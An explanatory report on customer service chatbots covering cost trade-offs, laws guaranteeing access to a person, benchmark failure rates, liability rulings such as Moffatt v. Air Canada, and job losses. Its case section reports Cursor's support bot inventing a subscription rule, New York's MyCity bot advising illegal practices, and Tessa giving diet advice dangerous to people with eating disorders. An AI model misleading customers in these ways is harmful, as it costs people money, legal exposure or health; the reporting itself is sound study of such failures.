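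The time customers spend also varies widely around the average. If the chatbot solves one problem in three, customers break even on average, but one in three finishes in 6 minutes while the other two spend 24 minutes each. Even at a 50 percent success rate, half of customers lose 6 minutes and must then explain their problem again, unless the company passes the chat on to the worker. Someone who hates that outcome has good reason to avoid the chatbot even when its success rate is somewhat above the break-even point, which may partly explain what Kagan and colleagues observed.

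A fair objection to the example is that if the chatbot takes cases off the queue, everyone else should wait less. At a success rate of 20 percent, customers would break even if the wait for a person fell from 10 minutes to 7. But the company saves the full $6 on each solved case only if it cuts staff hours to match, which leaves the queue about as long as before, so it has to choose how much of the gain to keep as savings and how much to use to shorten waits.

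The example also assumes that no customers give up. If some do, the company saves the cost of a worker without solving their problems. A chatbot that solved no cases would still pay for itself if more than 1 in 12 customers gave up, at least until losing those customers reduced sales.

Now suppose that customers can choose. Of every 100, 40 have a simple problem, which the chatbot solves half the time, and 60 have a problem it can never solve. Across all 100, that is a success rate of 20 percent, the same as before.

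| Arrangement | Company's cost for 100 customers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | $600 | 18.0 minutes |
| Everyone must start with the chatbot | $530 | 20.4 minutes |
| Free choice, and only those with simple problems use the chatbot | $500 | 16.8 minutes |
| Free choice, but half of those with simple problems avoid it too | $550 | 17.4 minutes |

If customers choose well, free choice is better for both sides than a compulsory chatbot, because the company no longer pays for 60 conversations that the chatbot can't resolve. Real customers won't always choose well, because they may not know whether their problem is simple, and gatekeeper aversion will send some of them to a person unnecessarily. In the last row, which allows for these mistakes, free choice costs the company $20 more than a compulsory chatbot but saves its customers five hours. A company that looks only at its own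 costs would therefore make the chatbot compulsory, which is the case for a rule guaranteeing the choice. The rule would matter less with a much better chatbot, because a compulsory chatbot would then do less harm.

### Where customers can insist on a person

The rules differ in what they require and in whether they apply yet.

| Place | What companies must do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
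| Spain | Offer a person at any point in a conversation with a bot | In force, but companies have until December 28, 2026 to adapt |
| EU | Tell people that they are dealing with an AI | In force since August 2, 2026 |
| EU, online platforms and marketplaces | Have a point of contact that isn't purely automated | In force |
| Netherlands | Always provide a route to an employee | Draft guidance, not binding |
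| California | Provide a person within 15 minutes, or schedule it within one business day | Starts January 1, 2027 |
| New York City | Say at the start that the service is automated | Proposed |

Spain's customer service law, *Ley 10/2025, de 26 de diciembre* (2025), is the most detailed. It bans answering machines and similar systems as the only way to get service. Companies may use bots but must let customers ask for a person at any point from the start. The person must answer in real time and identify themselves. A customer who is unhappy with that person can ask for a supervisor or a quality department in the same conversation. If the transfer would take three minutes or more, the company may instead get back to them the same working day. Companies may not cut customers off because of a long wait. In a dispute, the company must prove that it complied.

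The law covers suppliers of water, gas and electricity, passenger transport, post, telecommunications and financial services, whatever their size. In telecommunications and finance, industry-specific rules take precedence. Other companies that sell to consumers in Spain are covered if they, or the group they belong to, have at least 250 employees, more than €50 million in annual sales or more than €43 million in assets. The law therefore does not prevent a small web shop from offering only a chatbot for customer service.

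Companies must meet 95 percent of requests for a person, "on average", in under three minutes. This wording combines a percentage with an average, so it is unclear how much a few very long waits would count against a company. The rule could still affect chatbots considerably. In the invented example, cutting the wait from 10 minutes to 3 would reduce the total time with a person to 11 minutes, and the chatbot would have to solve more than half of all cases to be worth trying first.

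Customer service must also be open during the company's business hours, which the law defines for online sellers as the hours when customers can buy. Read literally, this would require a large web shop that takes orders all night to staff its customer service all night too. The law took effect on December 28, 2025, but gave companies 12 months to adapt (KPMG, 2026), so evidence on how it works won't be available until 2027.

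Customers in the EU have a right to know when they are talking to a chatbot. National authorities have been able to enforce the AI Act's disclosure rules for chatbots since August 2, 2026, according to CX Network's *The EU AI Act compliance checklist for customer service teams*. EU lawmakers postponed other parts of the act, but not these rules. The rules also apply to phone calls, where an AI receptionist must identify itself immediately, as NPO Radio 1's *AI-telefonist moet zich voortaan direct prijsgeven* reports. Companies in the EU can therefore no longer lawfully conceal a chatbot to avoid the drop in sales that Luo and colleagues found when customers were told about it.

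Knowing that they are talking to a bot doesn't help customers reach a person. EU consumers have no right to demand human contact that applies across industries, according to Inside Privacy. The European Commission could propose one in its planned Digital Fairness Act, a revision of consumer law that it had scheduled for the third quarter of 2026. The proposal would not be binding until the European Parliament and the member states adopted it.

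Some older rules indirectly help customers reach a person. Before concluding a contract online, companies must give customers a phone number and an email address, though a voice bot may answer the phone. In the Netherlands, the Consumentenbond says many companies don't put these details where customers can easily find them.

Dutch regulators want to go further. On November 30, 2026, the consumer authority ACM and the data protection authority published draft guidance on chatbots in customer contact. According to Nieuws.nl's *ACM* (2026), they did so because customers often get no proper answer, face endless questions or can't reach an employee. The regulators are particularly concerned about people in debt who have a question about a bill or a benefit, because their problems can pile up while they look for an answer.

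Welingelichte Kringen's *Vastgelopen in de chatbot?* (2026) says companies should ideally let customers choose between the chatbot and an employee at the start. This was also the cheapest arrangement in the invented example when customers chose well. A separate button in the chat is an alternative. It also says a chatbot should hand over by itself after failing to understand the customer a few times, which is a sensible precaution because late handovers achieved little at Taobao. Questions about illness, debt, a death or a divorce should go straight to a person. Employees don't have to be available day and night, but customers should get an answer within a reasonable time.

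In the draft, the regulators also object to chatbots that seem human. Two in three of the Dutch chatbots examined have a human name, and the regulators think an animation of someone typing gives the wrong impression too. If Crolic and colleagues are right, dropping these touches would cost companies little and spare them some customer anger. Nobody can be fined for ignoring the guidance itself, though parts of it restate binding law. Companies and others can comment until January 11, 2027, and the final version will follow.

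California has gone furthest in the United States. From January 1, 2027, Californians will have the right to speak to a human customer service worker, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026). The company must provide one within 15 minutes of the request or schedule the conversation within one business day. The second option makes this a much weaker promise than Spain's three minutes, because someone locked out of an account on a Friday evening might not hear from anyone until Monday.

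New York City's consumer department has proposed making it a deceptive trade practice to use a chatbot or automated phone menu without clearly telling customers at the start that they aren't dealing with a human, according to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service*. The rule would cover old push-button menus as well as AI, but it wouldn't give customers a right to speak to a person.

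A right to speak to a person won't necessarily make people like chatbots more. In Kagan and colleagues' experiments, the process already included a transfer to an expert, and participants were still reluctant to start with the chatbot. The right mainly helps customers whose problems the chatbot can't solve. They could skip the first 6 minutes, or at least be sure of reaching a person eventually.

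## How often do service chatbots give wrong answers, and who pays for them?

In tests with simulated customers, the best AI models of 2026 fail roughly one in ten requests when they have to follow a shop's rules, and about half in a harder banking test. Companies rarely publish error rates for the chatbots they run, so nobody knows how often real customers get wrong answers.

When a wrong answer costs a customer money, the company may have to pay. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to do so, and in June 2026 a German court took a similar view of Google's AI search summaries. But customers first have to notice the mistake, keep proof of it and bring a claim, so they probably bear most of the small losses.

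### How a simulated customer tests a chatbot

The best-known tests are the τ-bench family, which began in 2024 when Yao and colleagues built a simulated shop and a simulated airline. A second LLM plays the customer, following instructions that the chatbot can't see. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions, but the shop allows only one return or exchange per order. The customer's instructions are to choose whichever saves more money, so only one outcome is correct.

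To pass, the chatbot must leave the shop's database exactly right and give the customer the facts they asked for, in this case the amount saved each way. However, a chatbot can still pass if it breaks a rule without leaving a trace in the database, for example by acting before the customer says "yes".

Yao and colleagues also read 36 failures by GPT-4o, the best model they tested. In a little over half of them, the chatbot gave wrong information or got a detail wrong, for example by choosing the wrong lamp from a long list. In a quarter, it made the wrong decision under the shop's rules. One customer wanted to exchange two items, and the chatbot exchanged the first one immediately, which used up the only exchange allowed on that order. In the rest, it did only part of the job, such as checking the address on one order when the customer wanted every wrong address fixed.

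When researchers deleted the rules from GPT-4o's instructions, its score fell by only 4 points on the shop tasks but by 22 points on the airline tasks. So it had succeeded on the shop tasks mostly through common sense, which helps less with baggage allowances or with whether a passenger can claim a discount after flying.

### Scores in 2024 and 2026

Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026), in *J-tau*, built a Japanese version of the tests and also ran recent models on the English version. The tests now include phone support, where the chatbot has to guide customers through steps on their own phones. Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Knowledge*, added tests set at a bank, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis keeps a running list of scores for them in its *τ³-Banking Benchmark*.

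| Test (in English) | Early best score | Recent best score |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 35% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 87% (GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.2) |
| Shop | 61% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 89% (Qwen3.5-397B) |
| Phone support | Not in the 2024 test | 99% (Qwen3.5-397B) |
| Bank | 26% (GPT-5.2, March 2026) | 51% (Qwen3.8 Max) |

Developers have revised some tasks since 2024, so the scores aren't perfectly comparable, but the revisions can't explain such a large improvement.

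Some of the remaining failures come from flaws in the test. Yano and colleagues found that about 10 percent of the airline and shop tasks were invalid. For example, in some tasks the customer's instructions don't say which of several payment cards to use, so the chatbot has to guess. On the tasks that needed no repair, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 95 percent of the airline tasks, and Qwen3.5-397B completed 90 percent of the shop tasks. Most models did worse on the same tasks in Japanese.

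Yano and colleagues also found a scoring flaw that inflated the scores of weak models. The test treated empty replies and garbled commands as technical faults, retried them, and left the attempt out of the score if the fault persisted. Qwen3.5-4B, a very small model, scored 93 percent on the airline tasks this way, but 29 percent once such replies counted as failures. The flaw barely affected the best models, but it is a reason to be careful with published scores for small, cheap models, which a company might well choose for customer service.

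The bank is harder because the chatbot has to find the rules before it can follow them. The rules are spread over 698 documents, and an average task requires about 19 of these and between nine and ten actions. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the bank to freeze a card, but the rules and the card's history require the chatbot to cancel it instead. Finding the right documents is only part of the problem. When Shi and colleagues gave models exactly the documents they needed, the best one still completed only 40 percent of tasks.

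Small error rates also add up over long tasks. If a chatbot had a 93 percent chance of getting each action right, independently of the others, it would complete only about half of the tasks that need nine or ten actions. The bank's tasks were designed to include awkward cases, so the 51 percent doesn't mean that half of ordinary banking questions would go wrong.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

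Yao and colleagues call the chance of completing the same task on all of *k* tries pass^k. If a chatbot has a chance *p* of succeeding each time, and the tries are independent, then

pass^k = *p*^k.

As mentioned earlier, a chatbot that succeeds on 90 percent of tries has a 43 percent chance of succeeding eight times in a row (0.9^8). At 95 percent per try, the chance rises to 66 percent. To have a 90 percent chance of eight successes in a row, the chatbot would need to succeed on 98.7 percent of tries.

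A customer with one request needs the chatbot to succeed only once, so the 90 percent figure is the one that matters to them. Pass^k matters more to the company, which wants to know whether a chatbot that handled a request correctly in testing will also do so for the next eight customers who make the same request.

To estimate pass^*k*, researchers run each task several times and calculate the share of possible groups of *k* tries that contain only successes. If a chatbot completes a task on three of four tries, three of the six possible pairs contain only successes, so pass^2 for that task is 0.5. The published figure is the average over all tasks.

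Pass^8 can be much higher than the simple formula suggests, because tasks differ in difficulty. If a chatbot always completes nine tasks out of ten and never completes the tenth, its average success rate and its pass^8 are both 90 percent. GPT-4o averaged 61 percent on the shop tasks. Its pass^8 would have been 2 percent if all the tasks had been equally hard for it, and 61 percent if it had always completed some tasks and never the others. Yao and colleagues measured a little under 25 percent.

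Many of GPT-4o's failures must therefore have come from tasks it failed repeatedly. A company can find these tasks by testing and send such requests to a person. Occasional errors, such as one wrong answer in 20 attempts at the same request, are much harder to catch.

### Real people in place of simulated customers

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, had real people play the customer in 18 of the shop tasks, with GPT-4o as the chatbot. They chose the tasks so that the average success rate with simulated customers was 50 percent, and the rate with participants from the United States was 45 percent.

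That is fairly close, but the match was worse within groups of tasks. On tasks where the chatbot had succeeded 60 percent of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded 39 percent of the time with people. On tasks it had failed in all five simulated runs, it succeeded 31 percent of the time with people. Part of that second difference is probably luck, since a chatbot can fail five times in a row on a task it can sometimes complete.

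The chatbot also completed more tasks for white speakers of Standard American English (51 percent) than for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (39 percent). The difference remained after the researchers accounted for age, education and experience with AI. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52 percent and 33 percent, though only 22 of the Black speakers were in that age group. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a newer one might do better for everyone. But a company that tests its chatbot only on simulated customers could easily miss a gap like this.

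Small differences between models' scores mean little. GPT-4o's score on the full set of shop tasks moved by up to 9 points when Seshadri and colleagues changed only the LLM that played the customer.

### What audits show about chatbots in use

The figures companies publish mostly cover contacts that were deflected from human staff or resolved, and a contact counts as resolved even if the customer believed a wrong answer. Outside audits are rare and small.

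Canada's auditor general tested Charlie, the tax agency's chatbot, in 2025. According to Unpublished's *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot* (2025), Charlie answered two of six questions correctly, while other AI tools open to the public got five of six right. With only six questions, Charlie's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 4 to 78 percent.

CFJC Today (2025) reported that Charlie gave answers from scripts. It was not an LLM, so its errors show that chatbots can be wrong without hallucinating. The agency replaced it with a generative version in November 2025 and reported about 90 percent accuracy in tests before the release, according to Particle.news' *Auditor General Rebukes CRA's $18 Million 'Charlie' Chatbot for Inaccurate Answers*. That figure is the agency's own and doesn't cover live use.

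The agency's human staff did no better than the old chatbot. Auditors who phoned with general questions about individual taxes got accurate answers only 17 percent of the time, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025). On business taxes and benefits, staff were right just over half the time. The auditors made 167 calls, so this evidence is much stronger than the six questions to Charlie. To judge whether a chatbot leaves customers worse off, researchers also need the error rate of the people it replaces, which is measured even less often than the chatbot's.

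Many chatbots in use are also far less capable than those in the tests. DIGIT, a technology news site, reports that the firm BehindLogin reviewed the chatbots of 20 providers, including banks, and found that only six could complete tasks on a customer's account. The others can still misstate the rules for getting a refund, even though they can't issue one by mistake. Better figures may come from Ofcom, the British communications regulator, which is studying how AI affects telecoms customers. *The impact of AI adoption for telecoms customers* (Lowe and Zimeta, 2026) describes the consumer group Which?'s contribution to that project.

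### Cursor, MyCity and Tessa

In April 2025, some users of Cursor, an AI tool for programmers, found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. When one of them wrote to customer support, a reply signed "Sam" said that a subscription covered only one device, for security reasons. Sam was an AI, and there was no such rule. The user posted the reply on Reddit, where other users said they were canceling their subscriptions. Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, apologized and said that the company had refunded the user and would label AI replies. Here the company paid for the error, because programmers discuss their tools in public and can easily switch to another.

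New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to help business owners follow the law. In March 2024 the news site The Markup reported that the chatbot was giving illegal advice. It wrongly said that landlords in the city could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers, employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, and shops could refuse cash. The reporters had asked the questions themselves, so the story doesn't show how many people acted on the chatbot's answers. Mayor Eric Adams kept it online with warnings that its answers might be wrong, and his successor, Zohran Mamdani, said in January 2026 that he planned to shut it down. A warning mostly moves the risk to the user, because a shop owner who followed the advice would probably still have had to pay the fine.

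The Tessa chatbot could have done the most harm. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, decided to close its helpline, which was run by staff and volunteers, and offer Tessa among its other resources. Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had had an eating disorder, tried the chatbot in late May. It advised her to lose one to two pounds a week, count calories and weigh herself regularly. This is ordinary diet advice, but it can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. Maxwell posted about her experience, and the charity took Tessa offline within days.

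Researchers had written Tessa's answers by hand and tested them in a trial. The company that ran the chatbot later added generative AI, and the charity said it hadn't known about the change. The trial therefore provided no evidence about the version Maxwell used. The same problem arises whenever a company changes a chatbot's model without retesting the chatbot.

### What the tribunal decided about Air Canada

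On November 11, 2022, the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that a customer who had already traveled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the date on the ticket. Moffatt bought full-price tickets from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied within a week. Air Canada refused because its policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to in its reply, didn't allow applications after the trip.

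In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The airline offered a $200 coupon (amounts here are in Canadian dollars), but Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements.

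| What Moffatt had to prove | What the tribunal found |
|---|---|
| Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care | It did, because it was selling a service to a consumer |
| The statement was untrue or misleading | The chatbot contradicted the airline's own web page |
| Air Canada was negligent | It hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate |
| Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement | A customer has no reason to know which part of a website is right |
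| This caused a loss | Moffatt wouldn't have flown at the last minute at full fare |

One of Air Canada's three arguments against paying was that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that this "in effect" made the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that a chatbot is part of the company's website, and that the company is responsible for everything on it. In the ruling, the separate-entity claim is Rivers' reading of an argument that the airline never explained, though later accounts, such as the law firm McMillan's *A Word of Caution*, often say that Air Canada made the claim itself.

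The airline also pointed out that the correct rule was on another page. Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. Finally, Air Canada relied on its tariff, the contract that applies to its tickets, but this defense failed because the airline didn't provide a copy. A company that submits a contract with suitable terms as evidence might do better.

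The tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for a total of $812.02. It made two addition errors, understating the total of the two original fares by $10 and overstating the reduced fare for the outward flight by $10. Without these errors, its method gives $670.88 in damages.

### How far the ruling reaches

Moffatt could enforce the order like a court judgment, but other courts don't have to follow the reasoning. Neither side had a lawyer at the tribunal, and there was no oral hearing. *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, by the law scholar Hedley (2024), calls it "a low-level decision" with rather superficial analysis. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes it as a small step from earlier law on companies' liability for their automated tools. This makes the decision less important as a precedent, but other courts are more likely to rule the same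 way because they wouldn't need a new legal theory. Lawyers elsewhere already use the case as a reference point, including in South Africa, where *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability* (Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha, 2026) does so.

The chatbot in this case may also not have used an LLM. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) treats the case as a chatbot hallucination, but Air Canada never told the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, and Moffatt's chat took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A person may well have written the wrong answer in advance. By Rivers' reasoning, the company is responsible either way.

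The German decision did concern generative AI, though in a search engine rather than in customer service. *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) reports that on June 9, 2026, the Regional Court of Munich held Google directly liable for false claims in its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. The summaries had linked two Munich publishers to scams, although none of the cited sources did so. The court treated the claims as Google's own statements. It also rejected the argument that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources, much as Rivers had rejected Air Canada's point about the other page.

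If other courts agree, a general warning that "AI can make mistakes" will give a company little protection. But the Munich publishers were the subjects of the false claims, not customers who had relied on them, so a court could treat a service chatbot differently. Google said it would appeal, according to Texas Guardian's *German court holds Google responsible for AI search errors*.

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned in its 2023 report on chatbots that banks risk breaking consumer finance law if a chatbot gives inaccurate information or fails to recognize that a customer is invoking a legal right, such as the right to dispute a charge. The report applied existing law and created no new penalty for wrong answers.

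Even where the law favors the customer, claims will be rare. Webber and Newkirk (2026), in *Companies may be held liable when AI harms their clients and customers*, note that people often can't detect an AI error without checking it elsewhere. Moffatt discovered the error only because the airline refused to pay. Getting $812 then took 15 months, and few people would spend that long pursuing a $30 fee.

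Moffatt also had a screenshot. Someone who gets a wrong answer from a voice bot usually has no record of it, and often only the company has a transcript. Asking again may not reproduce the answer, because an LLM can respond differently to the same question.

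## How many customer service jobs has AI replaced?

Nobody knows exactly, because official job counts don't record why a job disappeared. Employer surveys suggest that AI has cut customer service staff by about 3 or 4 percent. One count of call center workers worldwide shows a 5.3 percent fall from all causes since the end of 2023. In July 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that some kinds of jobs would be "totally, totally gone" and gave customer support as his clearest example. By May 2026 he was "delighted to be wrong" about the speed of job losses, according to *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't* (Sellers, 2026).

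AI may have hurt people looking for a first job in customer service more than those who already had one. Many US companies now employ fewer service workers in their twenties than in 2022, though economists disagree about how much of the decline is due to AI.

### What service managers report

In October 2025, 20 percent of 321 customer service leaders said they had cut staff because of AI, according to Gartner (2025). Gibson (2026) reports in *AI’s effect on customer service headcount* that the figure was 21 percent in a newer Gartner survey of 275 leaders. Either figure could be off by about 5 points by chance, so the surveys show no clear change over the year.

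Among the organizations that had cut staff because of AI, the average cut was 16.7 percent of the workforce over 18 months. If every organization counts equally, and the other 79 percent cut nobody because of AI, the reduction across all of them is

0.21 × 16.7% ≈ 3.5%.

Counting organizations equally gives a bank with 10,000 service workers the same weight as a firm with 50. The same average cut would mean an overall reduction of 6.7 percent if the organizations that made cuts employed 40 percent of all the workers, but only 1.7 percent if they employed 10 percent.

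The analyst firm Cavell puts the number of human contact center workers worldwide at 15.3 million in 2025, according to Sellers. A cut of 3.5 percent would be about half a million jobs. This is only a rough estimate, because the organizations Gartner surveyed may not be typical of the world's call centers.

The estimate could be too high, because managers may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Gartner (2026) itself says that broader economic conditions influenced most recent reductions. In the newer survey, 7 percent of organizations had rehired after earlier cuts and 11 percent planned to within 18 months. If all the rehiring took place at organizations that had blamed AI, a third of those organizations have already reversed at least part of their cuts.

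Gartner forecasts that by 2027, half of the companies that attributed job cuts to AI will rehire for similar work under different job titles. Fewer than half of the jobs could return even if the forecast is correct, because a company that cut 200 workers and rehired five would count as rehiring.

The estimate could also be too low, because a company can shrink without dismissing anyone. If 30 of a call center's 100 workers leave in a year and the company doesn't replace them, it has 70 workers left, and its manager may attribute the drop to ordinary turnover. In the newer survey, 45 percent of leaders reported a hiring freeze, while 20 percent used forced reductions.

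The 2025 survey shows how much the wording matters. Gartner (2026) reports that 63 percent of the same 321 leaders were reducing frontline staff gradually by not replacing people who left, three times the share who said they had cut staff because of AI. Either many leaders don't think of unfilled vacancies as AI cuts, or many of these reductions had barely begun. Some 31 percent had made or were planning AI-related layoffs by the end of March 2027.

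The count also leaves out outsourced jobs. If an airline cancels its contract with a call center operator in Manila, the airline's own staff numbers stay the same. Surveys of cuts also don't include jobs that companies never created. In October 2025, 55 percent of leaders said their staffing was stable while they handled more customers. Cavell forecasts that the number of contact center workers will grow to 16.8 million by 2029, about 1.9 million fewer than without automation.

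### Four companies that credited AI

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time service workers. The figure measured workload, not layoffs. Klarna bought most of its customer service from outside firms, so most of the lost jobs would have been at other companies. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that too much attention to cost had lowered quality, and Klarna began recruiting people again. It kept the assistant and later that year raised its estimate to more than 850 workers, although news stories often described the rehiring as a retreat from AI.

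In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer service jobs because a new voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union challenged the decision, saying that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phone. In August the bank apologized, admitted that it still needed the jobs, and let the workers stay. Few announcements of AI job cuts are checked by people who can see how many calls are coming in.

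The largest of these cuts was at Salesforce, a business software company. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in September 2025 that it had cut 4,000 customer service roles because "I need less heads", according to Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*. The cut reduced the support staff from about 9,000 to 5,000. Salesforce sells the kind of AI it credited for the cut, so the claim also served as advertising. The company said that it had moved hundreds of people to other jobs and no longer needed to replace support engineers who left, so it eliminated the 4,000 jobs without dismissing that many people.

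Uber cut about 10 percent of its customer service staff in July 2026. It was the first time the company had directly linked job cuts to its AI strategy, according to IANS's *Uber trims 10 pc of customer service staff amid AI efficiency push* (2026). The headline of Moon's *Uber lays off 10 percent of its customer service team* (2026) adds "in favor of using AI", but Uber's internal memo gives a different reason. In the memo, the head of the division wrote that the organization had become too complex and divided, and that it needed a leaner structure before AI could reach its potential, according to *Uber客户服务部门裁员10%* (2026) by the Chinese technology site IT之家, which relays a Bloomberg report.

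Uber therefore cut these jobs more because it expected AI to do the work than because AI had already taken it over. It also told remote workers in the division to move to designated offices, which may lead some of them to quit. A manager at Uber could truthfully tell a survey that the company had cut jobs because of AI, even if its chatbots were not yet answering any more customers than before.

Economists have similar doubts about layoffs attributed to AI in general. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 review from the Stanford research institute SIEPR, notes that some companies seem to be cutting jobs to free up cash for AI investment or to reverse over-hiring during the pandemic. Erika McEntarfer, who co-wrote the review, ran the US Bureau of Labor Statistics until August 2025.

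### Fewer young workers in exposed jobs

Payroll records show who has a job, regardless of the reasons employers give for job cuts. The best-known study of these records, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses data from ADP, which runs payrolls for many US employers. The researchers followed a fixed set of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million workers a month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how much of the work an LLM could do or speed up, and divided them into five groups.

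Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three groups (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). This gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

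Customer service fits this pattern. In October 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the study every month, showed that employment had fallen noticeably among customer service representatives aged 22 to 25 and 26 to 30 but had grown in every older group. If chatbots were replacing customer service workers of all ages, employment should have fallen in the older groups too.

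Across exposed occupations, the gap comes from reduced hiring. Since 2022, young workers have left or lost their jobs less often, but firms have hired fewer of them. This is consistent with the hiring freezes in Gartner's survey.

The 19 percent is a gap between two groups, and it would be wrong to read it as the share of jobs that AI took. Exposed occupations differ from others in many ways. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, and adjusted for some of the differences:

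| What the comparison adjusts for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
| Remote work | −15 points |
| Education | −9 points (weak evidence) |
| All three | −8 points (could be chance) |

Adjusting for education makes the biggest difference. Jobs more exposed to AI employ more graduates, so anything else that hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, could look like an effect of AI. But AI may hurt graduates because it can do what they learned at university, in which case the adjustment removes part of the real effect. Education is a weaker explanation for customer service, where many jobs don't require a degree. In occupations with few graduates, young people's employment also fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed ones.

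The timing also weakens the case that AI caused the decline. According to SIEPR, two papers found that hiring in exposed occupations began to fall after US interest rates started rising in March 2022, some months before ChatGPT came out. Early chatbots also couldn't do much of a service worker's job. With the fullest set of adjustments, an earlier update of the payroll study found clear declines only from 2024. The technology was much better by then, so AI is a more plausible cause of the later decline than of the earlier one.

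Employment in exposed jobs has fallen further than it should have if companies were only correcting for hiring too many people during the pandemic. It did rise faster than elsewhere in 2020, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that it was back at its usual relative level by November 2022 and then kept falling for more than three years.

Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, blames a "low-hire, low-fire" job market, in which firms keep their staff but recruit few newcomers. In an interview with Fortune (2026), Brynjolfsson replied, "Whatever it is, it's not going away." Slok's account explains why young people suffer most, but by itself it doesn't explain why their employment grew in jobs less exposed to AI. One answer is that people are more likely to start exposed jobs after college, at 22 or later, so a general slowdown would hit workers of that age harder in those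 jobs. But the gap between more and less exposed jobs also appears among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree.

Offshoring is the most serious alternative explanation for lost customer service jobs. A job disappears from a US payroll whether it moves to Manila or a chatbot takes it over. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found the gap in jobs that people can't do remotely, so offshoring can't fully explain it across all exposed jobs. But it could explain a good deal of the gap in call centers, whose work is easy to send abroad.

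The firms in the sample also aren't typical, since they are larger than average and all stayed in business throughout. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 points in a large national survey, where it could be due to chance. The national comparison ends in 2024, so it can't show whether the gap has grown since.

Official job counts don't establish how many customer service jobs AI has replaced. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that there are roughly 2.8 million customer service representatives and forecasts a decline of about 5 percent over ten years. But its detailed survey of occupations combines three years of responses, so a sudden change shows up slowly. The monthly household survey is faster but includes too few young people in any one occupation to track them reliably.

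### Why a Danish study found no effect

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, had data on which workers and workplaces were using AI, which the US study lacked. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including customer support. They linked the answers to government records of each person's pay and hours, then compared people who used AI chatbots at work with similar people who didn't, before and after ChatGPT's release.

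The two groups' earnings and hours changed by about the same amount. The results rule out an average effect of more than 2 percent in either direction up to December 2024, and no single occupation showed a clear effect.

They also compared workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots with those that didn't. Employment of young people in jobs exposed to AI had fallen in Denmark too, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. This is the best evidence that something other than AI explains at least part of the decline, because if AI were the only cause, employment should have fallen faster at those workplaces.

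However, the study covered chatbots that workers use to draft replies or look things up, not autonomous chatbots that deal with customers directly. A company that puts an autonomous chatbot on its website may need fewer customer service staff, whether or not it encourages the remaining staff to use ChatGPT. The data also end in 2024, when few companies had chatbots that could handle a refund.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise broader problems with comparing companies that adopt AI to those that don't. Adopters may already have been growing faster, and surveys measure adoption poorly. A company may also stop hiring because it expects to use AI later. Uber's memo suggests this happens.

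So the Danish results weaken the case that giving workers AI tools had already eliminated many jobs by the end of 2024, but they are compatible with customer-facing chatbots reducing hiring. *How does AI change the work of the service staff who remain?* covers how those tools affect productivity.

### Call centers in the Philippines and India

If companies were replacing outsourced service workers with AI, call centers abroad should be losing jobs. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) reports that worldwide call center employment was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak in the latest figures. Employment has fallen year over year for eight straight quarters, after no year-over-year declines in the previous 62. The decline began in high-income countries.

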